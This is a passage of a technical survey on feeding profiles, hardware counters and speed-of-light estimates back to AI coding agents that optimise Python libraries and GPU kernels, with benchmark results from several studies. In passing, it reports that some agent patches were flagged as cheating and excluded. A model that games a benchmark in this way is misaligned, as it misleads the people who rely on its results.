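| 5 | Not reported | A further refinement | 5.85× |

In the original code, 80% of the run time went on creating those objects in C, where cProfile could not detect it. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that time alone would make the function up to five times as fast, so the first patch's 1.40× speedup left most of the possible gain unrealised. OpenHands, the standard agent used for comparison, stopped at its first shortcut. PerfAgent's second patch did not solve the problem either, but the next profile still showed the time spent creating objects, and the agent then wrote the C routine, the same approach the human expert had taken.

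Deng and colleagues picked this single task as an illustration, but the pattern holds more widely. PerfAgent edited compiled code on 48% of GSO tasks, compared with 31% for OpenHands. On 21 of the 102 tasks, PerfAgent edited compiled code while OpenHands edited only Python.

### Separating the effects of tests and profiles

Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in the same five-patch loop with four kinds of feedback to find out which mattered. They used all of GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite, the 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency. The expert-matching rates exclude patches flagged as cheating.

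| Feedback after each patch | GSO: correct | GSO: at least 1.2× | GSO: matched expert | SWE-fficiency-Lite: correct | SWE-fficiency-Lite: at least 1.2× | SWE-fficiency-Lite: matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | 91.2% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 80% | 64% | 46% |
| Run time and tests | 96.1% | 47.1% | 20.6% | 93% | 64% | 46% |
| Run time and profile | 95.1% | 70.6% | 34.4% | 83% | 73% | 57% |
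| All three | 96.1% | 77.5% | 39.2% | 90% | 83% | 74% |

OpenHands, without this loop, matched the expert on 19.6% of tasks in GSO and 26% in SWE-fficiency-Lite. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did so on 17.7% and 39%. Even with run times alone, the loop did better than either agent.

The profile helped most when combined with test results. With run times and test results, the agent matched the expert on 21 GSO tasks, and adding the profile raised that number to 40. With only run times, adding the profile raised it from 30 to 35. A plausible reason is that a profile leads the agent to make larger changes, which are more likely to break something, and the test results help it fix what breaks.

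Most of the gain came on tasks where the expert had changed compiled code. With run times and tests, the agent matched the expert on 6 of those 60 tasks, and adding the profile raised this to 19. On the 42 tasks where the expert had changed only Python, the number rose from 15 to 21.

### Why tests alone made GSO patches slower

When the agent got test results as well as run times, 21 fewer of its GSO patches reached a 1.2× speedup. Deng and colleagues report the drop without explaining it. The tests could help little, since 91% of the patches were correct without them. They may also have led the agent to make smaller, safer edits after a failure, and to use up part of its budget of five dollars and 200 steps per task on repairs. A profile would discourage the smaller edits by showing the agent that they leave the main bottleneck in place.

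The difficulty of compiled code can't be the whole explanation, because the number of matched tasks also fell on the Python-only subset, from 19 to 15. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, where the expert patches are much shorter, adding tests did not change the speed results. Comparing patch sizes and the money spent on repairs under each kind of feedback would help test both explanations.

The verifier should still give the model test results. *FormulaCode* (2026), another benchmark of optimisation in large codebases, reports that about 48.5% of candidate solutions failed because they were incorrect. It concludes that agents spend too much effort checking speed and too little checking that the code still works.

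### What about 100 tasks can settle

Each kind of feedback was run only once, so luck could explain some of these differences. Because every agent attempted the same tasks, two agents can be compared on the tasks where only one of them matched the expert. If they were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each such task. The paper reports these counts only for the full system, PerfAgent, against OpenHands. PerfAgent alone matched the expert on 27 GSO tasks and OpenHands alone on 7. Equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in a thousand times.

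For the other comparisons, the totals still set limits:

| GSO comparison | Tasks | Could it be luck? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a profile to run times: matched expert | 30 → 35 | Yes, even if every differing outcome favoured the profile |
| Adding tests to run times: matched expert | 30 → 21 | Yes, unless the two agents differed on at most 17 tasks |
| Adding tests to run times: at least 1.2× | 69 → 48 | Unlikely, whichever tasks differed |
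| Adding a profile to run times and tests: matched expert | 21 → 40 | Unlikely, whichever tasks differed |

"Unlikely" here means a chance below 5% for each comparison taken separately. The loss of speed with tests alone is therefore probably real, but the fall in the expert-matching rate from 29.4% to 20.6% is less certain. There is good evidence that a profile helps an agent that already gets test results, including a rise from 46 tasks to 74 on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

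The coin-toss test doesn't account for faults in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 expert patches met the benchmark's own rule in every replay, compared with 39 of 102 in GSO, so small differences on GSO deserve more caution. Repeating each run several times and reporting which tasks changed would be more informative than adding another agent to the table.

### Profiling instructions and repeated attempts

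Deng and colleagues also tried a simpler option, explaining in the prompt how to use the profiler and letting the agent decide when to run it. The agent matched the expert on 16.7% of GSO tasks, slightly fewer than OpenHands, and on 44% of SWE-fficiency-Lite. It reached a 1.2× speedup on 67.6% of GSO tasks, compared with 46.1% for OpenHands, so it found modest gains more often but not large ones. The profile summary alone doesn't explain the gap to PerfAgent's 39.2%, since the five-patch loop reached 29.4% without a profile.

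PerfAgent's gains might also have come simply from having more attempts. To check this, Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times on each task and picked the best patch using the benchmark's hidden tests, which no real user would have.

| | GSO: matched expert | GSO: cost per task | SWE-fficiency-Lite: matched expert | SWE-fficiency-Lite: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five OpenHands runs | 26.5% | $11.01 | 68% | $9.91 |
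| PerfAgent | 39.2% | $2.88 | 74% | $4.25 |

More attempts clearly don't explain the result on GSO. The evidence is weaker on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where PerfAgent led by only six tasks and the five attempts produced a speedup of at least 1.2× on 93% of tasks, compared with PerfAgent's 83%. Many of the benchmark's tasks need only a short Python edit, which an agent may find by trying several times. Still, PerfAgent achieved its small lead at less than half the cost and without access to the hidden tests.

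The open-weight model Kimi-K2 gained less from the same system. Its expert-matching rate rose from 3.9% to 5.9% on GSO, a difference of two tasks, and from 22% to 32% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Deng and colleagues observed that open models often struggled to identify the relevant part of the profile and make the change it pointed to. Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave models profiles and a catalogue of 43 optimisation techniques. GPT models usually returned two or three relevant suggestions, while some open models returned more than 20, most of them irrelevant. A verifier may help a weaker model more by reporting one hotspot with its source code than by reporting a long list.

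### Describing the problem in words

A profile shows where the time goes but not why the code there is slow. *LEO* (2026), which diagnoses slow GPU code, illustrates this with two reports about the same line. One only identifies line 56 as slow, while the other traces its delays to reads from widely spaced memory addresses. A model that gets only the location has to guess the cause and tends to try generic fixes.

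In *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) measured how much describing the problem helps. They collected 65 performance improvements from four Java projects and gave four models the original source files, with no profile or run times. The prompt contained no hint, the source code of the developers' performance benchmark, a short description of the problem, or both the benchmark and the description. They checked whether each working patch addressed the same bottleneck as the developer's.

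With no hint, 59% of the patches missed that bottleneck. Adding the benchmark code reduced this to 43%, and a description reduced it to 5%. Patches that missed the bottleneck had a median speedup of 1.01×, but finding it wasn't sufficient. Patches that addressed it differently from the developer reached only 1.11×, compared with 2.27× for those that used essentially the same method. Even with a description, only about a third of patches used the developer's method.

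In one task from the database engine Presto, the developer made the benchmark run about 145,000 times as fast by skipping a slow calculation whose result was often unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.03× when given no hint, only the benchmark code, or only the description. Given both the code and the description, it found the same shortcut and reached about 118,000×. The two hints probably supplied different information, since the description names the fault and the benchmark shows how the program calls the code.

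A wrong diagnosis can make code slower. In a task from Netty, a networking library, the developer achieved a 1.21× speedup by taking the newest item from a queue instead of the oldest, which made better use of the processor's cache. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly identified coordination between threads as the bottleneck, rewrote a frequently used method and slowed the code to between 0.34× and 0.80× of its original speed.

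A description can also reduce the speedup a model achieves. In one task from Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, the developer's patch gained only 1.05×. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 found a simpler method with no hint and reached 2.42× and 2.58×, but they reached only 1.06× and 1.05× with the description. In another Kafka task, the developer had split a lock into smaller ones. Given the benchmark code, Gemini avoided the lock and reached 8.81×, but it reached only 1.26× with the description.

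Yi, Gay and Leitner took these descriptions from developers' commit messages and issue reports, so the descriptions had the benefit of hindsight. An automatic diagnosis would be wrong more often, and even a correct one can commit the model to a mediocre solution. A verifier can reduce both risks by reporting the measurements with its diagnosis and presenting the diagnosis as a hypothesis.

### Comparing two similar programs

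Another way to show the model what makes a program slow is to give it a faster and a slower version. In *EFFIPAIR* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026), a model writes three solutions to a programming task. The system pairs the fastest correct solution with the slowest correct one that has a similar structure, judged by how many syntax elements of each type the programs contain. The model then gets both programs with a short profile of each and writes a new version. The system repeats this once and always keeps the fastest correct program so far.

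One task was to count the attendance records of a given length that satisfy certain rules. Two drafts used the same algorithm, but one stored a full table of intermediate results and took 1,086 milliseconds, while the other kept only the latest two rows and took 728. Given both drafts, the model replaced the loops over the rows with explicit updates, which cut the time to 523 milliseconds. In the next round it replaced the rows with six separate variables, which cut the time to 88.5 milliseconds.

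Neither draft contained the idea of using six variables, so the model did more than copy the faster one. It may not have needed the contrast between the two drafts either, since in another repetition both drafts stored the full table and the profiled time still fell from 1,259 to 162 milliseconds.

Hajizadeh and Jana tested each part of the method on the 142 tasks of ENAMEL, a benchmark that scores the efficiency of short Python functions against expert solutions. A score of 100 means the function is as efficient as the expert solution.

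| What the model sees when it revises | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision, fastest of three drafts | 71.5 | 83.7 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| One program | 75.1 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| One program with its profile | 79.1 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| Two random programs with profiles | 79.9 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Two similar programs with profiles | 80.3 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 73.9 |

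The full method scored highest for every model, but most of the improvement came from the profile. Adding a profile to a single program raised the score by 2.1 to 5.2 points. Adding a similar, slower program raised it by a further 0.2 to 1.2 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. Showing two programs may still be worthwhile when the system has already generated several drafts, because the comparison then requires only a longer prompt.

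On whole repositories, the method gained almost nothing. On 125 tasks from SWE-Perf, the average improvement was 1.24% with a pair of versions, 1.19% with a profile alone and 1.21% with no revision. But SWE-Perf can hardly detect a difference. Chen and colleagues found that only 11 of its 140 expert patches met the benchmark's own rule in every replay, and Hajizadeh and Jana excluded eight tasks because the expert's patch showed no gain. They also told the model which functions the expert had changed, so the experiment did not test whether a comparison helps to find the bottleneck. GSO or SWE-fficiency would be a better test of whether the method speeds up whole repositories and whether it helps to find the bottleneck.

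### Designing the profile report

The verifier's performance report should cover every layer that could contain the bottleneck. For a Python library, this includes the compiled code. For a program that spends much of its time waiting, it includes the operating system and any services the program calls. The report should also state how much of the run time it leaves out. If the functions in a profile add up to 20% of the time that a user waits, the verifier should tell the model that the other 80% is spent elsewhere.

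**The profile should exclude any setup that the timer excludes.** Suppose a script spends three seconds creating test data and one second on the operation to optimise. A function that takes 80% of the operation's time would account for only 20% of the script's, and the data generator would top the profile. But if users have to wait for a loading step on every run, both the profile and the score should include it.

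The report should include code that the model may not edit, marked as such. A patch to the pandas library can't change NumPy, even if most of the time goes there, but it can make pandas call NumPy once on a whole column instead of once per row. The call stack is most useful for code that the model can't change, because it shows which pandas function makes those calls.

**The verifier should profile again after each successful change.** If one function takes 80 seconds of a 100-second run and another takes 10, removing the first cost entirely raises the second function's share from 10% to 50%. Peng and colleagues profile only once to choose which functions to optimise, because the main hotspots in their test programs stayed largely the same. That saves time when a program has several independent bottlenecks. In the NumPy task, though, the cost that led to the fourth patch was inside the C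 routine that the agent had written for the third, so no profile of the original program could have shown it.

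## Using hardware counters to explain why code is slow

A profile can show that one loop takes 80% of the run time, but the loop could be waiting for data, doing more arithmetic than necessary, or waiting for each step to finish before it starts the next. These problems need different fixes, and hardware counters help tell them apart.

On a GPU, threads run in groups of 32 called warps. Each multiprocessor holds dozens of warps and issues instructions from those that are ready. A warp that has to wait, for example for data from memory, is stalled. A stall wastes no time if other warps are ready, so a GPU runs best when each multiprocessor holds many warps. Occupancy is the number of warps on a multiprocessor divided by the maximum it can hold.

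| Readings | Likely cause of slowness | Changes to try |
|---|---|---|
| Memory traffic near its peak, arithmetic units mostly idle | Memory bandwidth | Read each value once, fuse kernels, use a smaller number format |
| Arithmetic units near their peak | Arithmetic | Use tensor cores, do fewer operations |
| Both low, most warps stalled | Latency, the delay before each result arrives | Keep more warps available, request data earlier, make threads wait for each other less often |
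| Many very short kernels with idle time between them | Launch overhead | Fuse kernels or launch them as a group |

Counters for a single kernel can't reveal launch overhead, because the GPU loses that time between kernels. The verifier needs a timeline of when each kernel starts and stops.

A high reading can come from efficient code or from wasted work. Suppose a kernel that adds two arrays moves data at 90% of the peak rate. It may be running nearly as fast as the hardware allows, or it may be moving twice as much data as it needs to. The task requires 12 bytes per element, so if a counter records 24, half the traffic is unnecessary.

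### Opal's three sources

Opal, the system that Zaeed and colleagues built, can put three kinds of measurement in the model's prompt:

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware counters | Which events rise and fall with the run time | Which line of code causes them |
| Roofline position | Whether memory traffic or arithmetic limits the kernel | Which code change would help |
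| Stalls per code line | Which lines wait, and for what | How close the kernel is to the chip's limits |

The raw data is far too large for a prompt. For one 41-line kernel, the stall samples alone took up 990 MB. Opal keeps only the lines where a single kind of stall exceeds 10%, which reduces the samples to about 6 KB of text.

To choose among hundreds of counters, Opal runs the kernel with many different settings and looks for a few counters that together predict the run time. If $\mathbf{t}$ lists the run times and each row of $\mathbf{D}$ holds the counter values from one run, it looks for weights $\mathbf{a}$ that solve

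$$\min_{\mathbf{a}} \|\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{a}\|_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ non-zero weights}.$$

An exact search would take too long, so Opal uses a randomised approximation. It then gives the model the five most influential counters, each with a short description based on the chip maker's documentation. Three counters worked about as well.

A counter can predict run time without explaining it. For example, the number of instructions executed and the run time both rise with input size, even if the kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory.

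Zaeed and colleagues tested every combination of the three sources on eight kernels, using GPT-4o and an NVIDIA H100. With one source, run time fell by 1.2% to 64.9%, except on one kernel that showed no measurable gain. With all three, it fell by 31.8% to 44.5%, so combining the sources avoided the smallest gains but also missed the largest. Zaeed and colleagues observed that longer prompts often led the model to focus on less important bottlenecks.

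The ablation is weaker evidence for the value of counters than it appears from these figures. On five of the eight kernels, the model made the same edit, replacing an unnecessary memory copy with a command to wait for the GPU. An experienced programmer could find that copy by reading the code. GPT-4o suggested no optimisations when it received only the code, so the measurements prompted it to act, but almost any comment about performance might have had the same effect. A control with irrelevant measurements would test this.

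On AMD GPUs, the available tools supplied numbers without interpretation, and neither counters nor roofline data helped alone. With both, run time on the five simple kernels fell by 41.5% to 99.5%, again because of a single edit, this time to how the program launched its kernels. A 99.5% reduction is a speedup of about 200×, which is hard to believe for a kernel that still has to move the same data. Zaeed and colleagues say the edit removed unintended synchronous behaviour, so the timer may have stopped before the GPU had finished.

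### One kernel from readings to change

The 41-line kernel, called Accuracy, is a better test. It checks how often the right answer is among a classifier's top few predictions. The measurements showed that:

- on average, only 0.16 warps were ready to issue an instruction in each cycle;
- memory fetches used an average of 2.7 of the four 32-byte sectors in each cache line;
- warps often stalled while they waited for memory operations or for other threads.

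So the kernel was mainly waiting rather than calculating. GPT-4o added the keyword `__restrict__` to two pointers, a promise to the compiler that the arrays they point to don't overlap with other data. Without it, the compiler has to assume that a write to one array might change another, so it can't safely load values early or reuse ones already loaded.

Zaeed and colleagues then measured the kernel again:

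| Reading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles between instructions | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Warps ready per cycle | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Stall samples on the line with the reported drop | 45,387 | 22,642 |

The run time fell by 43% to 46%, depending on the input, a speedup of 1.76× to 1.83×. The instruction issue rate rose by almost the same factor (6.4/3.5 = 1.83), as we would expect if the new version executed about as many instructions but spent much less time waiting.

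The new readings confirm that the edit reduced waiting, but they don't confirm the model's explanation. That explanation was that `__restrict__` would reduce uncoalesced loads, in which the threads of a warp read scattered addresses that the GPU can't combine into a few large requests. The keyword doesn't change which addresses the threads read, so it's more likely that waiting fell because loads were issued earlier and less often.

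For this kernel, roofline data and stall data each led to a reduction of more than 45% when used alone, while the selected counters led to a reduction of only 1.2%. Those counters pointed to shared memory and to writes in the first-level cache, which would have been harder and riskier to change.

A vague description of a counter can also cause errors. One led the model to convert integers to floating point with `__int_as_float`, which keeps the bits and reads them as a float, so the integer 1 becomes about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The tests caught the mistake, and the model chose the correct conversion after Zaeed and colleagues rewrote the description.

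### Raw values can be worse than no profile

Gai and colleagues' KernelPro translates counter values into advice before the model sees them. It has 15 small programs that each look for one known problem. One finds the most common reason for stalled warps. If more than 40% of active warps are stalled for that reason, the program names the likely cause and lists fixes.

For example, one of KernelPro's kernels ran at 0.75× the speed of PyTorch. A counter showed that each request from a warp touched 17.86 memory sectors on average, when four would have been enough if the threads had read neighbouring 4-byte numbers. KernelPro's feedback to the model was to rearrange the reads so that neighbouring threads used neighbouring addresses, and the next working version reached 2.38×. The new profile showed that shared memory now limited occupancy, and a further change brought the speedup to 2.79×.

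To test whether translating counter values into advice matters, Gai and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42 KernelBench tasks with three kinds of feedback. The first contained only compilation and correctness errors. The second added about 50 raw counter values. The third contained the same raw values plus KernelPro's advice. Each task had 15 independent searches of 30 rounds, and the best result counted.

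| Feedback | Faster than PyTorch | Above 1.5× | Above 5× | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 32 of 42 | 23 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 3.35× |
| Errors and raw counters | 36 of 42 | 12 of 42 | 7 of 42 | 1.77× |
| Errors, raw counters and advice | 42 of 42 | 28 of 42 | 22 of 42 | 4.00× |

The model did much worse with raw counters than with no profile (p = 0.0007 in a paired test across tasks). Gai and colleagues think it tried to improve individual counters that had little effect on run time. The table fits that explanation. With raw counters, the model beat PyTorch on four more tasks than with no profile, but exceeded a 1.5× speedup on only about half as many. It seems to have made small adjustments where a different design would have helped more.

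The third condition still included the raw values in the prompt, so they did no lasting harm once they were explained. But KernelPro's advice combines an interpretation of the counters with general GPU knowledge, recommended libraries and sometimes sample code. Its most valuable suggestion, to move matrix multiplication to tensor cores, accounted for the largest improvement on nine tasks, with an average gain of 6.25× in that step. Such large gains are easier to get because KernelBench's standard baseline leaves TF32 off.

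Advice about tensor cores or NVIDIA's matrix library appeared on all 42 tasks, so the model couldn't have used its appearance to tell which tasks needed it. Giving the model a fixed page of the same advice, with no measurements, would show how much of the gain comes from the counters. Gains also followed some kinds of advice more often than others. Warnings that a kernel had run out of registers and was storing values in slower memory led to an improvement of more than 1.5× in 18% of cases, compared with 6% for advice on scattered memory reads and 4% for advice on loading several values at once.

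The absolute speedups vary a lot between experiments. Gai and colleagues tested nearly the same full system in two other comparisons, with the same model, type of GPU and 42 tasks, and its geometric mean speedup was 3.65× in one and 1.37× in the other. In the second, it beat PyTorch on only 26% of tasks, compared with 100% in the table above. That experiment used ten searches per task instead of 15, which hardly seems enough to explain the drop. Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments, but the full system's lead over using no profile, 4.00× to 3.35×, still deserves more caution than the large loss with raw counters.

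A smaller test supports the value of translation. On six Triton kernels used for running language models, both versions of the agent got the same raw measurements, but only one got advice. Gai and colleagues report average speedups of 2.02× with advice and 1.49× without it, a difference of 36%. However, the 2.02× average includes a 3.26× speedup on a kernel that the agent couldn't solve without advice, and the 1.49× average leaves that kernel out. On the five kernels that both versions solved, the averages are 1.84× and 1.49×, a difference of 23%. The agent did better with advice on four of the five.

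KernelPro runs every relevant check automatically. When the model could choose which checks to run, it typically used three or four per round, and the average speedup fell from 1.37× to 1.12× (p = 0.035). It may be hard to choose the right measurement before identifying what is wrong with the kernel.

### How many metrics to show

Fifty unexplained values may be too many for a model. *Less Is More* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how many a model can use, using AutoProfiler, a system that chooses measurements separately for each kernel. AutoProfiler first measures how busy the arithmetic units and main memory are. It then follows a decision tree in which each reading determines what to measure next, until it has a small set of values for the model.

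AutoProfiler builds the tree from a separate collection of kernels. During training, a language model proposes a new measurement or a new branch, and AutoProfiler keeps the change only if the model then writes faster kernels. After training, the tree can be used without a language model.

On 48 KernelBench kernels, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the code, the average speedups were:

| Measurements given to the model | Speedup |
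|---|---|
| None | 1.197× |
| A randomly chosen set | 1.215× |
| The best fixed set | 1.314× |
| A set chosen by AutoProfiler | 1.379× |

Random measurements hardly helped, while a well-chosen fixed set gave a clear improvement. Choosing separately for each kernel added another 5%.

A second experiment varied the number of metrics:

| Number of metrics | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.299× |
| 4 | 1.370× |
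| 6 | 1.261× |
| 8 | 1.231× |

The experiment shows that adding unselected metrics can reduce the benefit of selected ones, but it doesn't test whether four is the best number. The set of four came from AutoProfiler's training, while Wang and colleagues made the larger sets by adding metrics sampled from the profiler's full list. Eight metrics chosen as carefully as the original four might do better. Even with the padded set of eight, the model stayed slightly above the 1.197× it reached with no measurements, so this study doesn't reproduce KernelPro's finding that raw values are worse than none.

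The fixed set's score is also inconsistent, at 1.314× in the first experiment and 1.219× in the second. This 8% gap is larger than AutoProfiler's 5% lead over the fixed set, and about the same as the loss from using six metrics instead of four. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, which would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

Part of the evidence for choosing metrics separately for each kernel comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They optimised 128 kernels four times each, with a different fixed set of metrics each time. The best single set gave an average speedup of 1.332×. The "oracle", which is the best of the four results for each kernel, averaged 1.429×, or 7.3% higher.

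The oracle could not have scored lower than the fixed set, because it takes the best of four results, one of which is the fixed set's. Noise alone can also produce such a gain. The average over all four sets is 1.272×, so the oracle is about 12% above it. The largest of four random values from a normal distribution is, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean. If the model's results on a given kernel varied by about 11% between attempts, picking the best of four would give the whole 12% even if the choice of metrics made no difference. Using the same random seed doesn't remove this variation, because a different prompt leads the model to write different code.

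The four sets were best on 31, 27, 26 and 23 kernels, which is close to what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval by resampling the kernels, but every resample still contains results picked for being the highest. A fairer test would run each set several times, use half of the runs to choose the best set for each kernel, and score that set on the other half.

### Passing on a diagnosis instead of the counters

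*CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A "Judge" reads the code, the GPU's specifications and 24 counter values. It picks the three or four values that seem most important, names one bottleneck and proposes one change. A "Coder" then gets that proposal and the current code, but not the counter values.

In one example, the kernel computed cross-entropy, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. The counters showed that 23.7% of active warps were waiting at barriers, points where each thread in a block must wait for the others. The Judge proposed that threads exchange values directly within each warp, which cut the number of barriers from 16 to two. The speedup rose from 1.66× to 2.42×.

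Gai and colleagues describe CudaForge as comparable to their raw-counter condition, but CudaForge's designers selected the counters in advance, and its code-writing model gets an instruction instead of numbers. The poor result with 50 raw values is therefore not evidence against CudaForge's approach.

CudaForge's own comparison, on 25 KernelBench tasks with OpenAI's o3 as both models, also favours selection:

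| What the Judge sees | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available counters | 1.41× | 1.28× | 20 of 25 |
| 24 selected counters | 1.77× | 1.32× | 21 of 25 |

The means differ a lot, but the other two columns hardly change. A single task going from 1× to 10× could raise the mean this much. The gain was probably somewhat broader than that, because the 75th percentile also rose, from 1.49× to 1.74×.

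Another comparison, on all 250 tasks, suggests that the diagnosis matters more than access to the measurements. A single o3 model that received the hardware feedback and did all the fixing, diagnosis and rewriting itself averaged 1.11×. The average was 1.22× with a Judge that only helped to fix errors, and 1.68× with the full Judge, which also gave performance advice. The single model also produced fewer correct kernels, so its use of the counters doesn't explain the whole difference.

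To choose the 24 counters, the researchers had o3 write many versions of a kernel for each of several sample tasks, and for each task they kept ten with very different speeds. They then selected counters that correlated strongly with run time across the tasks. This method can select counters that don't explain why a kernel is slow. For example, one of the 24 is the number of cycles for which the multiprocessors were active. Its correlation with run time is 1.000 on one task, but counting these cycles is almost the same as measuring run time.

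Correlations between counters and speed can also be misleading. A high cache hit rate is normally a good sign, but on the two tasks for which the paper lists the figures, the slower kernels had higher L2 hit rates. A kernel can get a high hit rate by repeatedly requesting the same data. A faster kernel may keep that data in registers and make fewer requests, so the remaining requests are more likely to miss. A verifier can avoid misleading the model by reporting the number of requests alongside the hit rate.

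### Too many events for too few registers

Good interpretation doesn't help if the readings are wrong. *BayesPerf* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports that a CPU core can count hundreds of kinds of event but usually has only four to ten registers to count them with. If a user asks for more events than there are registers, Linux's profiler, perf, switches between the events and extrapolates each total from the time it spent counting that event (*Measuring Software Performance on Linux*, 2018).

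Suppose a program runs for ten seconds and perf counts cache misses for two of them. If it records 30 million misses, it scales that count to the full ten seconds and reports 150 million. This estimate is accurate only if those two seconds were typical of the whole run.

Banerjee and colleagues counted 35 events at once on an Intel processor and found an average error of 58% compared with runs that counted only four. They compared how the readings changed over time in separate runs, so the figure includes some ordinary variation between runs. Totals from a long, steady program should be more accurate. Still, an ordinary request can need enough counters to cause large errors. Intel's measure of how much a core's execution units and memory slow it down needs 16, and adding two related measures brings the total to 29.

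BayesPerf corrects hardware counter readings using known relationships between the events being counted. For example, the amount of data read from main memory should roughly match the number of cache misses multiplied by the size of a cache line. This correction reduced the average error from 40.1% to 7.6%. In ordinary software, it made each reading take about nine times as long, so BayesPerf includes special hardware to speed it up.

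A verifier can more simply run the same workload several times, counting only a few events in each run so that none has to share a register. Related events, such as cache requests and cache misses, should be counted in the same run. Otherwise a difference between two runs can look like a change in the hit rate.

GPU profilers also combine data from several runs of a kernel, which may explain some impossible values. In one CudaForge example, the reported memory traffic is 102.9% of the peak rate. The bytes may have come from one run and the time from another, or the stated peak may have been wrong. The diagnosis that memory bandwidth limited the kernel was probably still right, but the model shouldn't treat the extra 2.9% as meaningful.

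### Variation, overhead and differences between chips

Even a counter with its own register can give different counts for the same program. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, found that the count of completed instructions, which should be exact, varies between runs and is sometimes too high, even under strict control. *Deterministic Performance Counter Work* suggests that the cause is interrupts, unpredictable events that make the processor switch briefly to the operating system. When the processor switches back, it seems to count part of the return instruction as part of the program.

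A small overcount makes little difference to a diagnosis based on a threshold such as 40% stalled warps. It matters more if the verifier reports that one version of a program executed 0.1% fewer instructions than another, so the verifier should repeat such a comparison and give the spread, as it would for run times.

Other work on the machine can distort the counts too. *Accuracy of Performance Counter Measurements* (2009) reports that the hardware alone can't separate events caused by different software threads. A verifier therefore needs profiling software that keeps a separate count for each thread.

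Collecting more counters also takes longer. CudaForge needed about 40 minutes per kernel with all available counters, compared with 26.5 minutes with the selected 24. Part of the difference comes from the extra text the Judge has to read.

Finally, advice for one chip may not suit another. Banerjee and colleagues report that two Intel processors from the same Haswell family offer 400 and 1,623 programmable events, although both have the same number of registers. *Hardware Performance Counter Issues* adds that chip designers give the correctness of counters a low priority, so events with the same name may give different counts on different processors.

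A correct reading can still lead to bad advice if the model applies the wrong hardware limit. Later in the cross-entropy example, CudaForge's Judge read about 48 active warps per multiprocessor and advised the Coder to use fewer registers so that 64 would fit. That is the limit on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, but the test GPU, an Ada-generation RTX 6000, can hold only 48, so its multiprocessors were already full. The next round removed a repeated read from main memory, and the speedup still rose from 3.44× to 3.76× over the two rounds.

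Tensor cores cause a similar problem. On an H100, the older type of tensor-core instruction reaches only about 63% of the chip's peak rate, so a kernel written for an A100 may need new instructions even if it already uses tensor cores. A tensor-core reading of zero is also ambiguous, because the kernel may contain no tensor-core instructions or leave the matrix multiplication to a library that runs separately. KernelPro checks the compiled machine code to tell which. While optimising one kernel on an H100, it found 37 versions that compiled and ran but contained no tensor-core instructions.

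A verifier can prevent some of these errors by reporting each value with the limit for the chip in use. For example, it can report "48 of 48 possible warps" instead of "48 warps", so that the model doesn't have to guess whether occupancy is already at its maximum.

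## Telling the model how much improvement is still possible

An agent that knows only that its code is faster than before can't tell whether to continue. On repository tasks, agents tend to stop at the first patch that passes the tests and runs noticeably faster, so PerfAgent keeps asking for further patches. On GPU kernels, agents also continue for too long. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can't easily tell when further attempts have stopped helping. These attempts are slow, and in one run of 40 on a single problem, compiling, running and profiling took 79% of the time, while the model's own work took the rest.

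To tell a model how much improvement is still possible, a verifier needs an estimate of the shortest time in which any program could do the task. A profile can't provide this because it describes only the current version. It may show that a kernel spends most of its time reading memory, but not whether a different design could read less.

### From PyTorch code to a hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench calculates this estimate with a tool called SOLAR, which starts from the PyTorch code that defines the task. According to Lin and colleagues, SOLAR first runs the code once and records every operation, the sizes of its inputs and outputs, and which other operations use its results.

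SOLAR then rewrites each operation in index notation. A matrix multiplication becomes $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$, which shows that it takes one multiplication and about one addition for every combination of $i$, $j$ and $k$. SOLAR keeps a table of these translations. If an operation isn't in the table, a language model writes a translation, and SOLAR compares the translation's output with PyTorch's before adding the translation to the table.

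Finally, SOLAR adds up the arithmetic and the data movement for the whole task and takes the larger of the two times:

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{W}\right).$$

Here $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $P$ is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, $B$ is the number of bytes to move and $W$ is the peak memory bandwidth. SOL stands for "speed of light". The byte count assumes the program fuses its operations, so it includes the task's inputs and final outputs but not the intermediate results passed between operations.

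One of the benchmark's tasks, from the language model Jamba, multiplies two matrices and adds a third array. It moves about 126 MB and does about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. At the B200's 8 TB per second, moving the data takes 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the shortest possible runtime. The arithmetic rate used to calculate this limit has to match the clock frequency in the test, because a rate for a faster clock would give a limit that no kernel could reach.

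The basic calculation also assumes that each input crosses the memory bus only once. When matrices are too large to fit on the chip, the kernel has to fetch some data again. SOLAR can account for this with Orojenesis, a method that calculates how much data must move for a given amount of on-chip memory.

### The SOL score

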